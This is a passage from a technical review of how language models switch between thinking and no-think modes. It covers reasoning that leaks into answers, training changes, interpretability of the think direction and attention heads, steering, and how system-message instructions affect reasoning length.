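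These results seem to conflict with the ThinkFollow score of 98.9, probably because the two tests measure different things. A model can leave its thinking block empty, which counts as switching modes correctly, and still reason in its answer. The tests also used different models, Qwen3-32B for the ThinkFollow score and, in Wang and colleagues' test, smaller models that had learned to switch by imitation.

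The leakage rate depends heavily on the type of question. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models from four companies with built-in thinking off or at its minimum. A judge looked for at least one step of inference in the text around the answer. It found one in about 5% of responses to yes-or-no questions, 46% of responses to multiple-choice questions and almost all responses to open-ended questions. Five human annotators agreed with the judge on an average of 98.8% of the labels they checked.

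The 92% to 100% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to every question Qwen3 receives. Two of the three benchmarks Wang and colleagues used have open-ended mathematical answers. The third, GPQA, is multiple-choice, and the judge still found reasoning in at least 96% of those responses, perhaps because the questions are so hard. At least one of the prompts also asked the model to reason step by step, which works against the switch.

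When a model has tools, its reasoning can appear in its tool calls. Ronacher reports that some older models with thinking disabled wrote their thoughts into commands for the computer's command line, which then discarded the text.

Some of the leakage comes from mixing the two modes in training. Wang and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics: one only on thinking examples, one only on no-think examples and one on both. On MATH500, the no-think version wrote an average of 430 tokens and never used words such as "wait". In no-think mode, the mixed version averaged 2,971 tokens and used such words more than 64,000 times across the test. It also solved 77% of the problems, compared with 53% for the no-think version, so the extra text probably helped.

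Mixing can't explain everything, because the version trained only on no-think examples still wrote far more than a final answer. Those examples almost certainly contained worked solutions. The model learned from them to be brief and leave out the thinking block, but also to write out the steps.

### Four changes to the training

Wang and colleagues looked for ways to make the no-think mode more distinct. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with thinking examples that DeepSeek-R1 had written and no-think examples from an existing collection of solutions. Four changes mattered:

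- using more examples;
- taking the thinking and no-think examples from different questions, instead of giving each question one of each;
- raising the proportion of no-think examples;
- training on thinking examples first and adding the no-think examples in a second phase.

The table shows the average length of no-think responses on MATH500, in tokens, before and after each change.

| Change | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
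|---|---|---|
| 140,000 examples instead of 20,000 | 2,214 → 776 | 1,111 → 781 |
| Different questions for the two modes (40,000 examples) | 1,438 → 943 | 1,118 → 1,097 |
| Twice as many no-think as thinking examples, instead of roughly equal numbers (80,000 examples) | 1,086 → 761 | 900 → 811 |
| Two phases instead of one (140,000 examples) | 776 → 586 | 781 → 732 |

The amount of data had the largest effect on both models. Using different questions made little difference to Llama, and with only 20,000 examples it slightly lengthened the no-think responses.

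The changes can also reduce accuracy. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama on four no-think examples for every thinking example, its accuracy in thinking mode fell from 78% to 70%. They recommend a moderate increase in no-think examples, which they report leaves accuracy largely unaffected. Two-phase training on 20,000 examples shortened Qwen's no-think responses from 2,214 tokens to 870, but also lowered their accuracy from 60% to 47%. With 140,000 examples, Qwen's no-think accuracy hardly changed, but Llama's fell from 58% to 51%.

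Wang and colleagues suggest that two phases help because thinking examples influence the model more during training than no-think examples do. In mixed training, the thinking examples would dominate and make it harder for the model to learn to answer briefly. If the model has already learned to reason, the second phase only has to teach it when to reason. They call this the interference hypothesis and say they haven't tested it directly.

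Their final recipe combined 140,000 examples with two-phase training. They kept both kinds of example for each question, because using different questions would have made the dataset smaller. Compared with mixed training on 80,000 examples, the recipe cut Qwen's no-think responses on MATH500 from 1,086 tokens to 586, and the number of words such as "wait" from 5,917 to 522. Accuracy stayed at about 63%. Mixed training on 140,000 examples reduced the length to 776 tokens, so the extra data accounts for about three-fifths of the reduction and the second phase for the rest.

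The recipe worked less well on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. It shortened no-think responses from 2,014 tokens to 957, but accuracy fell from 81% to 61%. Much of the removed text had apparently been helping the model reach the right answer.

No combination of these changes separated the two modes completely. Some of the same researchers later changed the model's architecture instead. In *Path-Lock Expert*, a marker in the prompt sends the whole response through one of two separate sets of components, one for thinking and one for answering directly.

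## What happens inside a model when the switch is set?

Qwen3 uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in both its thinking and no-think modes. Only a few tokens at the end of the prompt differ, but they affect the thousands that follow. Because Qwen3 is an open model, researchers can trace this effect inside it.

At each token, every layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and each head divides its attention among the tokens in shares that add up to 100%. To find out which activations matter, researchers use a method called patching, in which they replace some activations in one run with those from another and see how the output changes.

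### The think direction

In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In think mode, the prompt stops where the reply begins, and the model opens a thinking block itself. In no-think mode, the chat template adds an empty thinking block of four tokens: an opening marker, a blank line, a closing marker and another blank line.

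To isolate the effect of the prefix, the researchers gave the model the same recorded responses after each version of the prompt. They averaged the activations at the middle layer over all the response tokens and subtracted one average from the other:

v = h(think) − h(no-think)

They call v the think direction. Since the responses are identical in both runs, v can't reflect a difference in their wording.

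The direction also provides a scale for measuring later changes. If further training changes the average no-think activations by δ, then

α = (δ · v) / (v · v)

An α of 0 means no movement along the think direction, and an α of 1 means movement as large as the difference between the modes. At α = 0.56, the model's activations have moved slightly more than halfway from no-think towards think. This value doesn't measure how often the model reasons or how long its replies are, and it leaves out movement in other directions. In the model that reached 0.56, movement in other directions was about as large, at 0.58 times the length of v.

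### Training one mode moves it towards the other

Zhu and colleagues trained the models on mathematics with reinforcement learning, always in no-think mode, and rewarded only correct final answers. They tested the models on 90 problems from the AIME competitions of 2022 to 2024. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, but the ranges in the last column cover all three model sizes.

| | No-think, before training | No-think, after training | Think mode, before training |
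|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 43% | 74% |
| Average response, in tokens | 2,700 | 7,200 | 16,000–18,000 |
| Words such as "wait" per response | 1.3 | 13.0 | about 120–130 |
| α | 0 | 0.56 | 1 |

The smaller models changed in the same way but moved less, reaching an α of 0.40 and 0.21.

Training may have taught the models new ways to solve problems, or it may have brought existing think-mode behavior into no-think mode. The researchers call the second possibility "thinking leakage". This is narrower than the term's other sense, which is reasoning that appears in the visible answer.

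In one test, the researchers multiplied the changes that training had made to the weights of Qwen3-8B. The resulting models wrote the marker that closes a thinking block, although the template had already closed the block and the reward did not encourage writing the marker. The original model never wrote it in 1,260 no-think responses, but when the changes were tripled, 51% of responses contained it. Across all the scaled models, the marker typically came 91% of the way through the response, compared with 92% in think mode. Accuracy rose to at most 72%, below the 74% of think mode. The 72% is probably a slight overestimate, because the researchers chose the multipliers using the same 90 problems on which they measured accuracy.

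### Swapping eight dimensions

At each layer, the activations of Qwen3-8B are a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers used only the original model to pick eight directions per layer that separate the two modes, including the think direction. The trained model then generated answers while the original model processed the same tokens. At every layer except the last, the researchers replaced the trained model's position along those eight directions with the original model's. They also ran the experiment in reverse.

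| Directions replaced | Share of the accuracy gain removed from the trained model | Share transferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight that separate the modes | 75% | 50% |
| Eight along which activations vary most | 22% | 25% |
| Eight random directions | −3% | 10% |
| The think direction alone | 22% | not reported |

The first swap lowered the trained model's accuracy from 41% to 24%, close to the original model's 19% in this experiment. It also cut the average response from 7,000 tokens to 4,200. Each figure comes from only two responses per problem, so the shares are rough. For example, the 10% that random directions seemed to transfer is about two percentage points of accuracy and may be due to chance. Still, the difference between 75% and 22% supports the leakage explanation for much of the gain.

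The think direction alone accounts for less than a third of the eight directions' combined effect, so the modes differ in more than this one direction. Steering, which means adding a direction to the activations as the model writes, also suggests this. Adding the think direction to the original model in no-think mode raised its accuracy from 19% to 60% and lengthened its responses to 15,800 tokens. At half that strength, the steered model used words such as "wait" about as often as the trained model but solved only 29% of the problems, compared with the trained model's 43%, so training had done something more useful than shift the activations in this direction.

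Rewards for correct answers may favor think mode because correct answers were slightly more like think-mode text than incorrect answers to the same question. One trial training step on these rewards raised α by 0.0075. When the researchers shuffled the rewards among answers to the same question, α fell by 0.0022.

### The heads that attend to the empty block

The empty block can influence later tokens only through attention. About 90% of the attention heads in each model gave it less than 1% of their attention. In Qwen3-8B, only 7 of 1,152 heads gave it 10% or more.

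Zhu and colleagues ran the original model on recorded no-think responses while blocking selected heads from attending to the empty block. They measured α and how far the model's next-token predictions moved towards those of think mode.

| Change to Qwen3-8B in no-think mode | α | Movement towards think-mode predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the empty block | 1.03 | 93% |
| Block attention to it in all heads | 1.11 | 89% |
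| Block it in the 5% of heads that attend to it most | 0.78 | 72% |
| Block it in a random 5% of heads | 0.03 | 3% |
| Block it in the 1% of heads that attend to it most | 0.59 | 53% |

A small group of heads therefore carries most of the signal that keeps the model in no-think mode. The group is larger in Qwen3-1.7B, where blocking the top 1% of heads gave an α of only 0.11.

The same heads account for much of the change from training. One head in the eighteenth layer of Qwen3-8B gives a quarter of its attention to the empty block. Replacing only this head's output in the original model with its output from the trained model produced 44% of the shift along the think direction. The effects of different heads overlap, so they can't be added together.

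In these head experiments the models only processed recorded text and wrote none of their own, so it remains unclear whether a model with these heads blocked would produce long chains of thought. The measurements also leave out the first token of the reply, where the modes differ most. The gap between their predictions there is 17 to 20 nats (a logarithmic unit), which means that the first tokens think mode favors are, on average, over 20 million times less likely in no-think mode. At later tokens the gap averages only 0.02 to 0.03 nats, but over 2,000 tokens that adds up to 40 to 60 nats. The switch seems to work both by changing the first token and by slightly changing the predictions for every token after it.

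More attention heads may attend to the empty block at the start of the response. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that many heads did so when Qwen3-4B generated its first token in response to harmful requests.

### Steering by the first word, or from inside

The first word of a chain of thought can affect its length even without a template switch. In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared the shortest and longest chains of thought from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On MATH500, the shortest tended to begin with "To" or "First" and the longest with "Okay" or "Alright". When the researchers forced the chain of thought to start with "To", responses became 5.4 times shorter on average across four benchmarks, and the model kept about 60% of its original accuracy on the harder reasoning tasks. It still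 reasoned, but moved directly from one step to the next with less planning and checking.

Lin and colleagues also found a direction in the activations that separates quick reasoning from slow. Adding it made the chains of thought in four models, including Qwen3-8B, more concise, and subtracting it made them longer and more careful.

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, got a similar result from the questions alone. They averaged the activations for hard maths questions at the point where the thinking block opens, then subtracted the average for easy ones. Shifting a model's activations along this direction lengthened its reasoning, and shifting them the other way shortened it, partly by changing how likely the model was to write the closing marker. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025)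 used other directions to increase or decrease behaviours within the reasoning, such as backtracking. None of these three studies turned reasoning on in a model that would otherwise have answered directly.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) paired base models with reasoning models built from them. The base model wrote the text, and wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which kind of reasoning step to steer the base model towards. For models trained purely by reinforcement learning, steering only about 5% to 12% of the tokens recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap. For models that had learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, the method recovered 11%. Reinforcement learning seems mostly to teach a model when to use steps it already knows, which fits Zhu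 and colleagues' account of the gain in no-think mode. Imitation seems to add new steps. The smaller Qwen3 models learned both of their modes partly by imitation, so if their no-think mode draws on abilities from think mode, those abilities may not have come from the base model.

### Reasoning that continues after the end marker

If the empty block works through attention, a closing marker that gets too little attention may fail to stop the reasoning. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two methods that save tokens by inserting the closing marker partway through a chain of thought, once the model's provisional answer seems settled. Sometimes the model kept reasoning after the marker, then wrote a second one and answered.

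| Model | Responses with a second closing marker, by method |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% and 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% and 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% and 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% and 22.8% |

The text before the second marker looked like the missing part of the chain of thought. In R1-Distill-14B, it contained nearly all the uses of "wait" and tended to be longer when the early stop had removed more reasoning. On MATH500 problems, the model never wrote a second marker when it had ended the reasoning itself, but wrote one about 40% of the time when the early stop had removed more than 90% of the reasoning.

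The researchers then raised later tokens' attention to the inserted marker. With one of the two methods, the rate for R1-Distill-14B fell from 16.3% to 3.8%, and the text after the marker shrank from 1,252 tokens to 667. Raising attention to the token just before the marker had the opposite effect, so the result depends on the marker itself. Inserting the marker twice worked almost as well, lowering the rate to 4.4%. Forbidding the model to write a second marker didn't help, and the text after the first one grew to 2,189 tokens.

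Too little attention doesn't explain every case. The same change lowered QwQ-32B's rate only from 33.9% to 28.0%. That model also wrote a second marker in 60% of responses when the researchers skipped the thinking block altogether. They attribute this to a pattern learned in training.

This extra reasoning was often useful. Among the 99 MATH500 responses in which R1-Distill-14B had continued reasoning, raising attention to the marker lowered accuracy from 92% to 80%.

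A model may still be reasoning even if it rarely writes a second marker. When the thinking block was skipped, Qwen3-14B never wrote a second marker, but its visible answers averaged 2,903 tokens, compared with 822 after a full chain of thought. Much of the difference is probably reasoning that moved into the answer.

### Does a sentence in a system message work the same way?

In three small models, Zhu and colleagues found heads that attend to an empty thinking block in the template. A system message that says "answer directly" contains no such block, but it may lead the model to produce one. Alibaba trained Qwen3 to begin its reply with an empty block when the prompt contains the no-think command. The same heads could then attend to that block and affect the rest of the reply. A plain English instruction that never produces an empty block would have to work some other way.

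Models' behavior suggests that switching thinking off and asking for only the answer have different effects. Lei and colleagues took five models with thinking fully switched off and added a strict request for the answer alone. On open-ended questions, the share of replies that contained nothing but the answer rose from almost zero to about 40%. The researchers make no claims about what happened inside the models.

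*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what ordinary wording does inside a model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the model's activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that differed between prompts asking for a direct answer and prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning.

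In Llama 3.1 8B, which has no trained switch, boosting one such feature at only the first generated token was enough to start a chain of thought, even though the direct prompt asked for an answer without explanation. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 24.5% to 73.3%, compared with 79.3% for the step-by-step prompt. In one example, the most likely first tokens had been numbers and symbols, and the boost made "Let" the most likely instead. Prompts that said "think carefully", "explain" or "solve carefully" activated the same feature. A prompt that asked for "First" and "Next" but no actual reasoning activated it even less than the direct prompt. Differently worded encouraging messages may therefore work by activating the same feature, at least in this model.

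The feature can start reasoning, but this doesn't prove that ordinary prompts start reasoning by activating it. Across 200 problems, the correlation between the kind of prompt and the feature's activation was only 0.14. The step-by-step prompts also changed both the system message and the user's message, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Suppressing the features also doesn't seem to turn off step-by-step reasoning. Suppressing 25 of them in Qwen3-4B under a step-by-step prompt cut accuracy on GSM8K from 61% to 12%, but responses grew from 421 tokens to 479. A system message that suppresses reasoning isn't meant to have that effect.

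He and colleagues also tried steering Qwen3-4B with the difference in average activations between the two kinds of prompt, but accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 34.6%. They measured the difference at the last token of the prompt and added it once. Zhu and colleagues had steered Qwen3-8B into long reasoning with an average difference, but they averaged over whole responses and added the result at every token. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found that the choice of source activations alone can substantially affect whether steering works, so the failure of one direction is weak evidence that no direction would work.

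A direct test would keep the template fixed, add one sentence to the system message and block the model's attention to that sentence. *HIPO* (2026), which trains models to prioritize the system message, measured how much attention Qwen3-1.7B paid to the system message just before replying to each of 200 prompts. But it did not block that attention, and it warns that attention weights are not strict proof of cause.

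## How well do ordinary instructions in a system message work?

Most developers can't train a model to recognize a new switch, but they can add a sentence to its system message. How well this works seems to depend on where the model reasons. When a chat model reasons in its visible answer, a plain instruction can often stop almost all of it. Similar instructions usually only shorten the thinking of a reasoning model that thinks in a separate block, typically by less than a third, and some have no clear effect.

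### Early tests with one added sentence

In an early test, Hagendorff and colleagues added the sentence "Let's use algebra to solve this problem." to each of their trick problems. GPT-3-davinci-003 then wrote a chain of thought for every problem, having written none before.

Their request for the shortest possible answer had the opposite effect on ChatGPT. Both ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 stopped writing chains of thought, although they had reasoned about most of the problems without being asked.

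The instructions moved almost every question from one extreme to the other, so the overall figures can't be averages of very different results on different questions. But the test covered only three types of problem. It also used a setting that always picks the most likely token, so it can't show how close the model came to giving the opposite kind of reply to each question.

Both sentences were in the user's text, directly after the problem, so the study doesn't show what a system message would have done. These models also had no thinking block. Any reasoning they wrote was part of the answer, so asking for a short answer also meant asking them not to reason.

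### System messages that end the reasoning

In *DynamicMind*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested system messages on two chat models of this kind, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The "fast" message told the model to respond with its first thought and allowed no reasoning or explanation. The "normal" message said only that the model was a helpful assistant. The "slow" message told it to break the problem into small steps and verify each one. The table shows the average response length in tokens.

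| Message | Llama, maths | Llama, common sense | Qwen, maths | Qwen, common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Normal | 377 | 8 | 405 | 11 |
| Slow | 646 | 298 | 488 | 369 |

On maths problems, responses to the fast message averaged no more than 12 tokens, long enough for little more than the answer. The researchers also stopped fast responses at 128 tokens, which would have cut off any long reasoning. But fewer than one response in ten can have reached that limit, because otherwise the averages would have been higher.

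On the common-sense questions, both models already answered in about ten tokens, so the fast message had almost nothing to remove. The slow message lengthened Llama's average response from 8 tokens to 298.

Li and colleagues don't report how many responses contained reasoning, but they did compare response lengths for individual questions. To train a program that chooses between the three messages, they ran each training question ten times with each message. They then dropped every question whose average response length did not increase as expected from the fast message to the slow one. The number of dropped questions would roughly measure how often the messages failed, but they don't report it.

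A message can also end the reasoning by accident. In *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025) tried eight system messages on five small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) with the GSM8K problems. If a model's template had no place for a system message, they put the text in the user's message. Their baseline message asked for step-by-step reasoning followed by the answer. The table shows the average response length in tokens for the baseline and four of the others.

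| Message | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 2 | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-Math | DeepSeekMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 220 | 200 | 301 | 306 | 182 |
| Baseline plus "Be concise." | 168 | 163 | 258 | 304 | 181 |
| Baseline plus a request for fewer words and compact expressions | 144 | 145 | 146 | 304 | 182 |
| Think a bit, in at most 100 words | 130 | 130 | 69 | 298 | 173 |
| Solve step by step in as few words as possible | 50 | 50 | 8 | 297 | 177 |

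The last message still asked for a step-by-step solution, but Qwen2.5-3B wrote only eight tokens on average, about enough for "The answer is" and a number. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 15%, which also suggests that it had stopped reasoning. Llama and Gemma averaged about 50 tokens with the same message. They may have written a few terse steps in every reply, or normal solutions in some replies and only the answer in the rest.

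The two models specialized for mathematics hardly responded to any of these messages, although they too reasoned in the visible answer. Another message, which told the model to estimate how many tokens it needed and then use fewer, made their responses longer. Qwen2.5-Math's average response doubled to 610 tokens, while Qwen2.5-3B's fell to 30. Instructions therefore don't always control a model's reasoning, even when that reasoning is visible.

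### Reasoning models that think a little less

*SEER* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar request on models that think in a separate block. The system message read: "Please provide your reasoning as concisely as possible, avoiding redundant or unnecessary steps." The tests used two sets of short Python programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP-Sanitized. The baseline prompt neither encouraged nor limited reasoning. The table shows the average chain-of-thought length in tokens, without and with the message.

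| Model | HumanEval | MBPP-Sanitized |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3,640 → 3,063 (−16%) | 2,568 → 2,564 (−0.2%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,839 → 3,464 (−10%) | 2,459 → 1,946 (−21%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 3,282 → 2,890 (−12%) | 2,078 → 1,952 (−6%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3,136 → 2,610 (−17%) | 2,333 → 1,890 (−19%) |
| QwQ-32B | 2,363 → 2,236 (−5%) | 1,929 → 1,779 (−8%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 3,604 → 2,490 (−31%) | 3,663 → 2,545 (−31%) |
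| gpt-oss-20b | 481 → 238 (−51%) | 470 → 241 (−49%) |

Six of the seven models still wrote well over a thousand tokens before answering. The seventh, gpt-oss-20b, cut its reasoning by about half. Huang and colleagues suggest that it responded more because OpenAI had trained it to reason at different lengths. It also had the shortest chains of thought to begin with, so it cut only 243 tokens per problem on HumanEval, compared with 1,114 for Qwen3-8B. The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, since reasoning models can write chains of very different lengths for the same problem.

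Instructions in the user's text had a similarly modest effect. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), which measures whether models think too much about easy questions and too little about hard ones, tested two added instructions on Qwen3 models. Asking the models not to overthink shortened their thinking by 23% on the easy questions and 6% on the hard ones. Adding "Let's think step by step", which had greatly improved models' results in 2022, lengthened their thinking by 10% on the easy questions and 3% on the hard ones.

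Naming an exact number of tokens doesn't seem to give developers much more control. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave seven small reasoning models programming problems with instructions added to them, and used no system message. One instruction set a limit of 8,000 reasoning tokens. With it, the share of OLMo3-7B's responses over the limit fell from 36% to 22%. Most of the other models changed much less.

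A different instruction worked better for Qwen3-8B. It discouraged step-by-step reasoning and asked the model to briefly consider a few points, such as the program's inputs, outputs and edge cases. The share of responses in which the model reached its 32,000-token limit while still thinking fell from 21.4% to 3.6%. In Nvidia's OpenReason-7B, that share rose with every instruction the researchers tried.

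Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) needed models to reason longer for their experiments in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. They gave Claude and several open models a system message with a budget, such as 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, a phrase such as "think harder", and an instruction in capital letters to use the whole budget. Models reasoned longer when the budget was larger, but the researchers describe the correlation as modest, and the length didn't rise in proportion to the budget.

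In the no-reasoning condition, Gema and colleagues began the system message with "Don't think", but they also turned off Claude's thinking mode and gave the open models an empty thinking block. We therefore can't tell from their results whether the instruction alone would have stopped the models from thinking.

### Why the thinking block is harder to control

In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared instructions about a model's thinking with instructions about its visible answer. They gave six open reasoning models 300 questions, each with one rule in the user's text, such as a word limit, a required language, or a ban on commas. In one condition, the rule applied to the thinking. In the other, the models had to write out their reasoning in the visible answer and apply the rule there.

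On average, the models followed 57.3% of the rules in their visible answers but only 15.6% in their thinking. The researchers suggest that this gap comes from training, because the reward in reinforcement learning depends mainly on whether the final answer is correct, not on how the model reaches it. This fits the results from chat models, which reason in the visible answer, where developers train them to follow instructions.

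Whether models complied also depended on the type of rule. DeepSeek-R1 always thought in the language it was told to use, but none of the six models ever thought entirely in capital letters. Word limits pose a special difficulty because a model may start by discussing the limit. When asked to work out 10 + 5 and reason in fewer than five words, DeepSeek-R1 began its thinking with a sentence about the user wanting fewer than five words, which broke the rule before it reached the sum.

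When the researchers told a model it had broken a rule and let it try again, average compliance in the thinking rose by 16.6 percentage points, but every model still followed fewer than 45% of the rules. Kwon and colleagues warn that the second attempt is a different kind of task because the model can work from its earlier reasoning. It often thinks for less time as a result, which makes a word limit easier to meet.

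### Messages for models that decide whether to think

Many of the models in these tests always think unless software stops them. Claude decides whether to think on each request, and Anthropic calls that decision "promptable". Anthropic suggests that developers use one system message if the model thinks too often and another if it thinks too rarely.

The suppressing message says that thinking adds delay and is worthwhile only if it will meaningfully improve the answer, typically on problems that need several steps of reasoning. It ends with "When in doubt, respond directly." The encouraging message is shorter: "This task involves multistep reasoning. Think carefully before responding."

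The suppressing message gives the model a condition to apply to each request rather than forbidding thinking, so a model that stops thinking about some questions but not others may be following it correctly. The encouraging message begins with a claim about the task. It may work partly by changing the model's estimate of the question's difficulty, as a user's request did in one of ByteDance's models.

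Anthropic advises developers to set the effort level first and add a message only if the model still thinks too much or too little. At high effort, the default on most of its models, Claude thinks on most requests that would benefit. At low effort, it skips thinking for simple tasks. Anthropic also warns that results can depend on the exact wording, and recommends trying a more direct version if the first one fails. It doesn't report how often Claude thinks with either message, so we can't tell from its advice how large the effects are.

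For a single request, Anthropic suggests adding an instruction to the user's message rather than the system message, such as "Please think hard before responding." or "Answer directly without deliberating." The second instruction doesn't reliably reduce thinking on two of its recent models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

A small test suggests that a written instruction can increase reasoning as much as raising the effort setting from low to high. Raindrop, a company that sells monitoring software for AI agents, reports in its article *Think harder* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used an average of 60 reasoning tokens at low effort. When the user's message also told it to think hard and check its work, it used 114, about the same as the 113 it used at high effort without that instruction.

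### Reasoning that moves into the answer

A system message can reduce the number of reasoning tokens in several ways. If it ends the reasoning, the count drops to zero and the visible answer contains no working. If it shortens the reasoning, the count drops but stays above zero. If it moves the reasoning into the visible answer, the count drops and the answer gets longer. Telling these apart requires counting the tokens in both the reasoning and the answer for every response, and preferably reading the answers.

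Published tests often leave out the length of either the reasoning or the answer. Huang and colleagues report only the length of the chain of thought for their conciseness message. With that message, gpt-oss-20b wrote 243 fewer reasoning tokens per HumanEval problem, but some of the missing steps could have reappeared in its answers.

Encouraging messages can also add text outside the thinking block. Raindrop found that when Claude Opus 5 ran at low effort, asking it to think hard raised its total from 424 tokens to 704 but its reasoning tokens only from 42 to 54, so almost all of the added text was in the visible answer. Raindrop's article describes this as reasoning spilling into the output. Some of the added text may instead have been a fuller explanation written after the model had reached its answer, since the instruction also asked it to be thorough.

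Models sometimes apply an instruction to the wrong part of the reply. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) reports a test in which researchers told open reasoning models to begin their thinking with the sentence "I am a large language model." Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small did so on slightly more than half of the 198 graduate-level science questions, and the other models did so on half or fewer. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B wrote the sentence at the start of the visible answer instead.

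A request for brief reasoning could fail in the same way, with the model giving a shorter answer after just as much reasoning. A developer who saw only the answer would probably conclude that the message had worked.

### System message or user message?

Raindrop also compared putting such a request in the system message with putting it in the user's message. It tested three OpenAI models and two Claude models at several effort levels, for a total of 26 combinations of model and effort. The request to think hard produced more tokens when it was in the user's message in 23 of the combinations. "Keep your reasoning brief." produced fewer tokens when it was in the user's message in 22.

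Some of the differences were large. At high effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 1,383 tokens when the user's message told it to think hard and 1,120 when the system message did. It used 552 tokens when the user's message asked for brevity and 805 when the system message did.

The comparisons favored the user's message 23 to 3. A result at least as lopsided in that direction would occur by chance about once in 23,000 tests if placement made no difference and the 26 comparisons were independent. They weren't independent, because all of them used the same three easy maths problems, one of which asked how many ways the letters of MISSISSIPPI can be arranged. The test is therefore good evidence about those problems, but only weak evidence about others. The totals also include the visible answer, so they don't show how much of the difference was in the thinking.

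Moving a sentence from the system message to the user's message changes the marker that identifies its author, and may also put the sentence closer to the start of the reply. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, separated these two changes. Ni gave Qwen3.5-27B, with its thinking mode off, multiple-choice questions that it could reliably answer. Each prompt contained a note recommending a wrong answer, and Ni measured how often the model followed the note.

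When a note in the user's message simply stated the wrong answer, the error rate was 7.8 percentage points lower with the note before the question than after the answer options. Moving the note from before the question to the end of the system message, which changed the marker but not the position, shifted the error rate by only a few points.

When the note also contained a persuasive false argument, moving the note before the question had the opposite effect, raising the error rate by 27.3 points. "Think hard" is more like the short note than the argument, so its effect might also be stronger near the end of the prompt. That would fit Raindrop's result, but Ni tested wrong advice on one model, not instructions about reasoning.

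Other research does not show that instructions generally work better in the user's message. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models up to 160 rules for writing an essay, placed before the task in either the system message or the user's message. With all 160 rules, putting them in the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 points for one Qwen model. It lowered compliance by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 points for another Qwen model, and made no detectable difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

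Instructions are also not always most useful in the place where a model follows them most strictly. *SCOPE* (2025) tested guidelines for an AI agent on GAIA, a set of tasks that require tools such as web search. When the guidelines were in the user's message instead of the system message, the agent made fewer errors along the way and reached its step limit in 130 tasks rather than 227. But it completed only 41% of the tasks correctly, compared with 46% when they were in the system message.

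The researchers suspect that the agent followed guidelines in the user's message too strictly and gave up early, but treated guidelines in the system message as background. The agent took almost the same total number of steps in both cases (7,408 and 7,430), so it can't simply have done less work overall.

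## Why does the same instruction work on one question and not on another?

A system message can reduce a model's tendency to reason by the same amount on every question, yet stop it from reasoning on some and barely change what it does on others. This happens if the model's tendency to reason without the message differs between questions. The size of the reduction may also differ between questions, because of the wording of the question or the message. Published results contain signs of both but don't show how much each contributes.

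### One threshold for every question

The simpler possibility, which Anthropic describes, is that guidance in the system message shifts the model's threshold for thinking on every request.

Suppose question i has a tendency aᵢ to make the model reason, and the model has a threshold t. Because sampling is partly random, the model sometimes reasons about a question below the threshold and sometimes skips one above it. A standard way to write this is

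ln[pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)] = aᵢ − t

where pᵢ is the question's trigger rate. The left side is called the log-odds. It is zero at a trigger rate of 50%, positive above that and negative below it. A suppressing message that raises t by 2 lowers the log-odds of every question by 2, which divides the odds of reasoning by about 7.4.

| Trigger rate without the message | Trigger rate with it | Change |
|---|---|---|
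| 99% | 93% | −6 points |
| 90% | 55% | −35 points |
| 73% | 27% | −46 points |
| 50% | 12% | −38 points |
| 20% | 3% | −17 points |
| 5% | 0.7% | −4 points |

The pressure is the same in every row, but the effect ranges from 4 to 46 percentage points. When the baseline is 5%, the model rarely reasons even without the message, so the rate can fall by at most 5 points. A baseline of 99% leaves much more room for a drop, but the question's tendency is so far above the threshold that the model still reasons nearly every time.

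An encouraging message of the same strength would raise the 5% question to 28% and the 99% question only to 99.9%. An encouraging message may therefore work well on a question where a suppressing one has little effect.

Log-odds suit this problem because of how models choose tokens. A model gives each possible next token a score, and at the standard sampling setting, the difference between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In ByteDance's adaptive model, one token determines whether the model reasons. If a message changed the relevant scores by the same amounts on every question, it would shift the log-odds equally, but messages don't necessarily do this.

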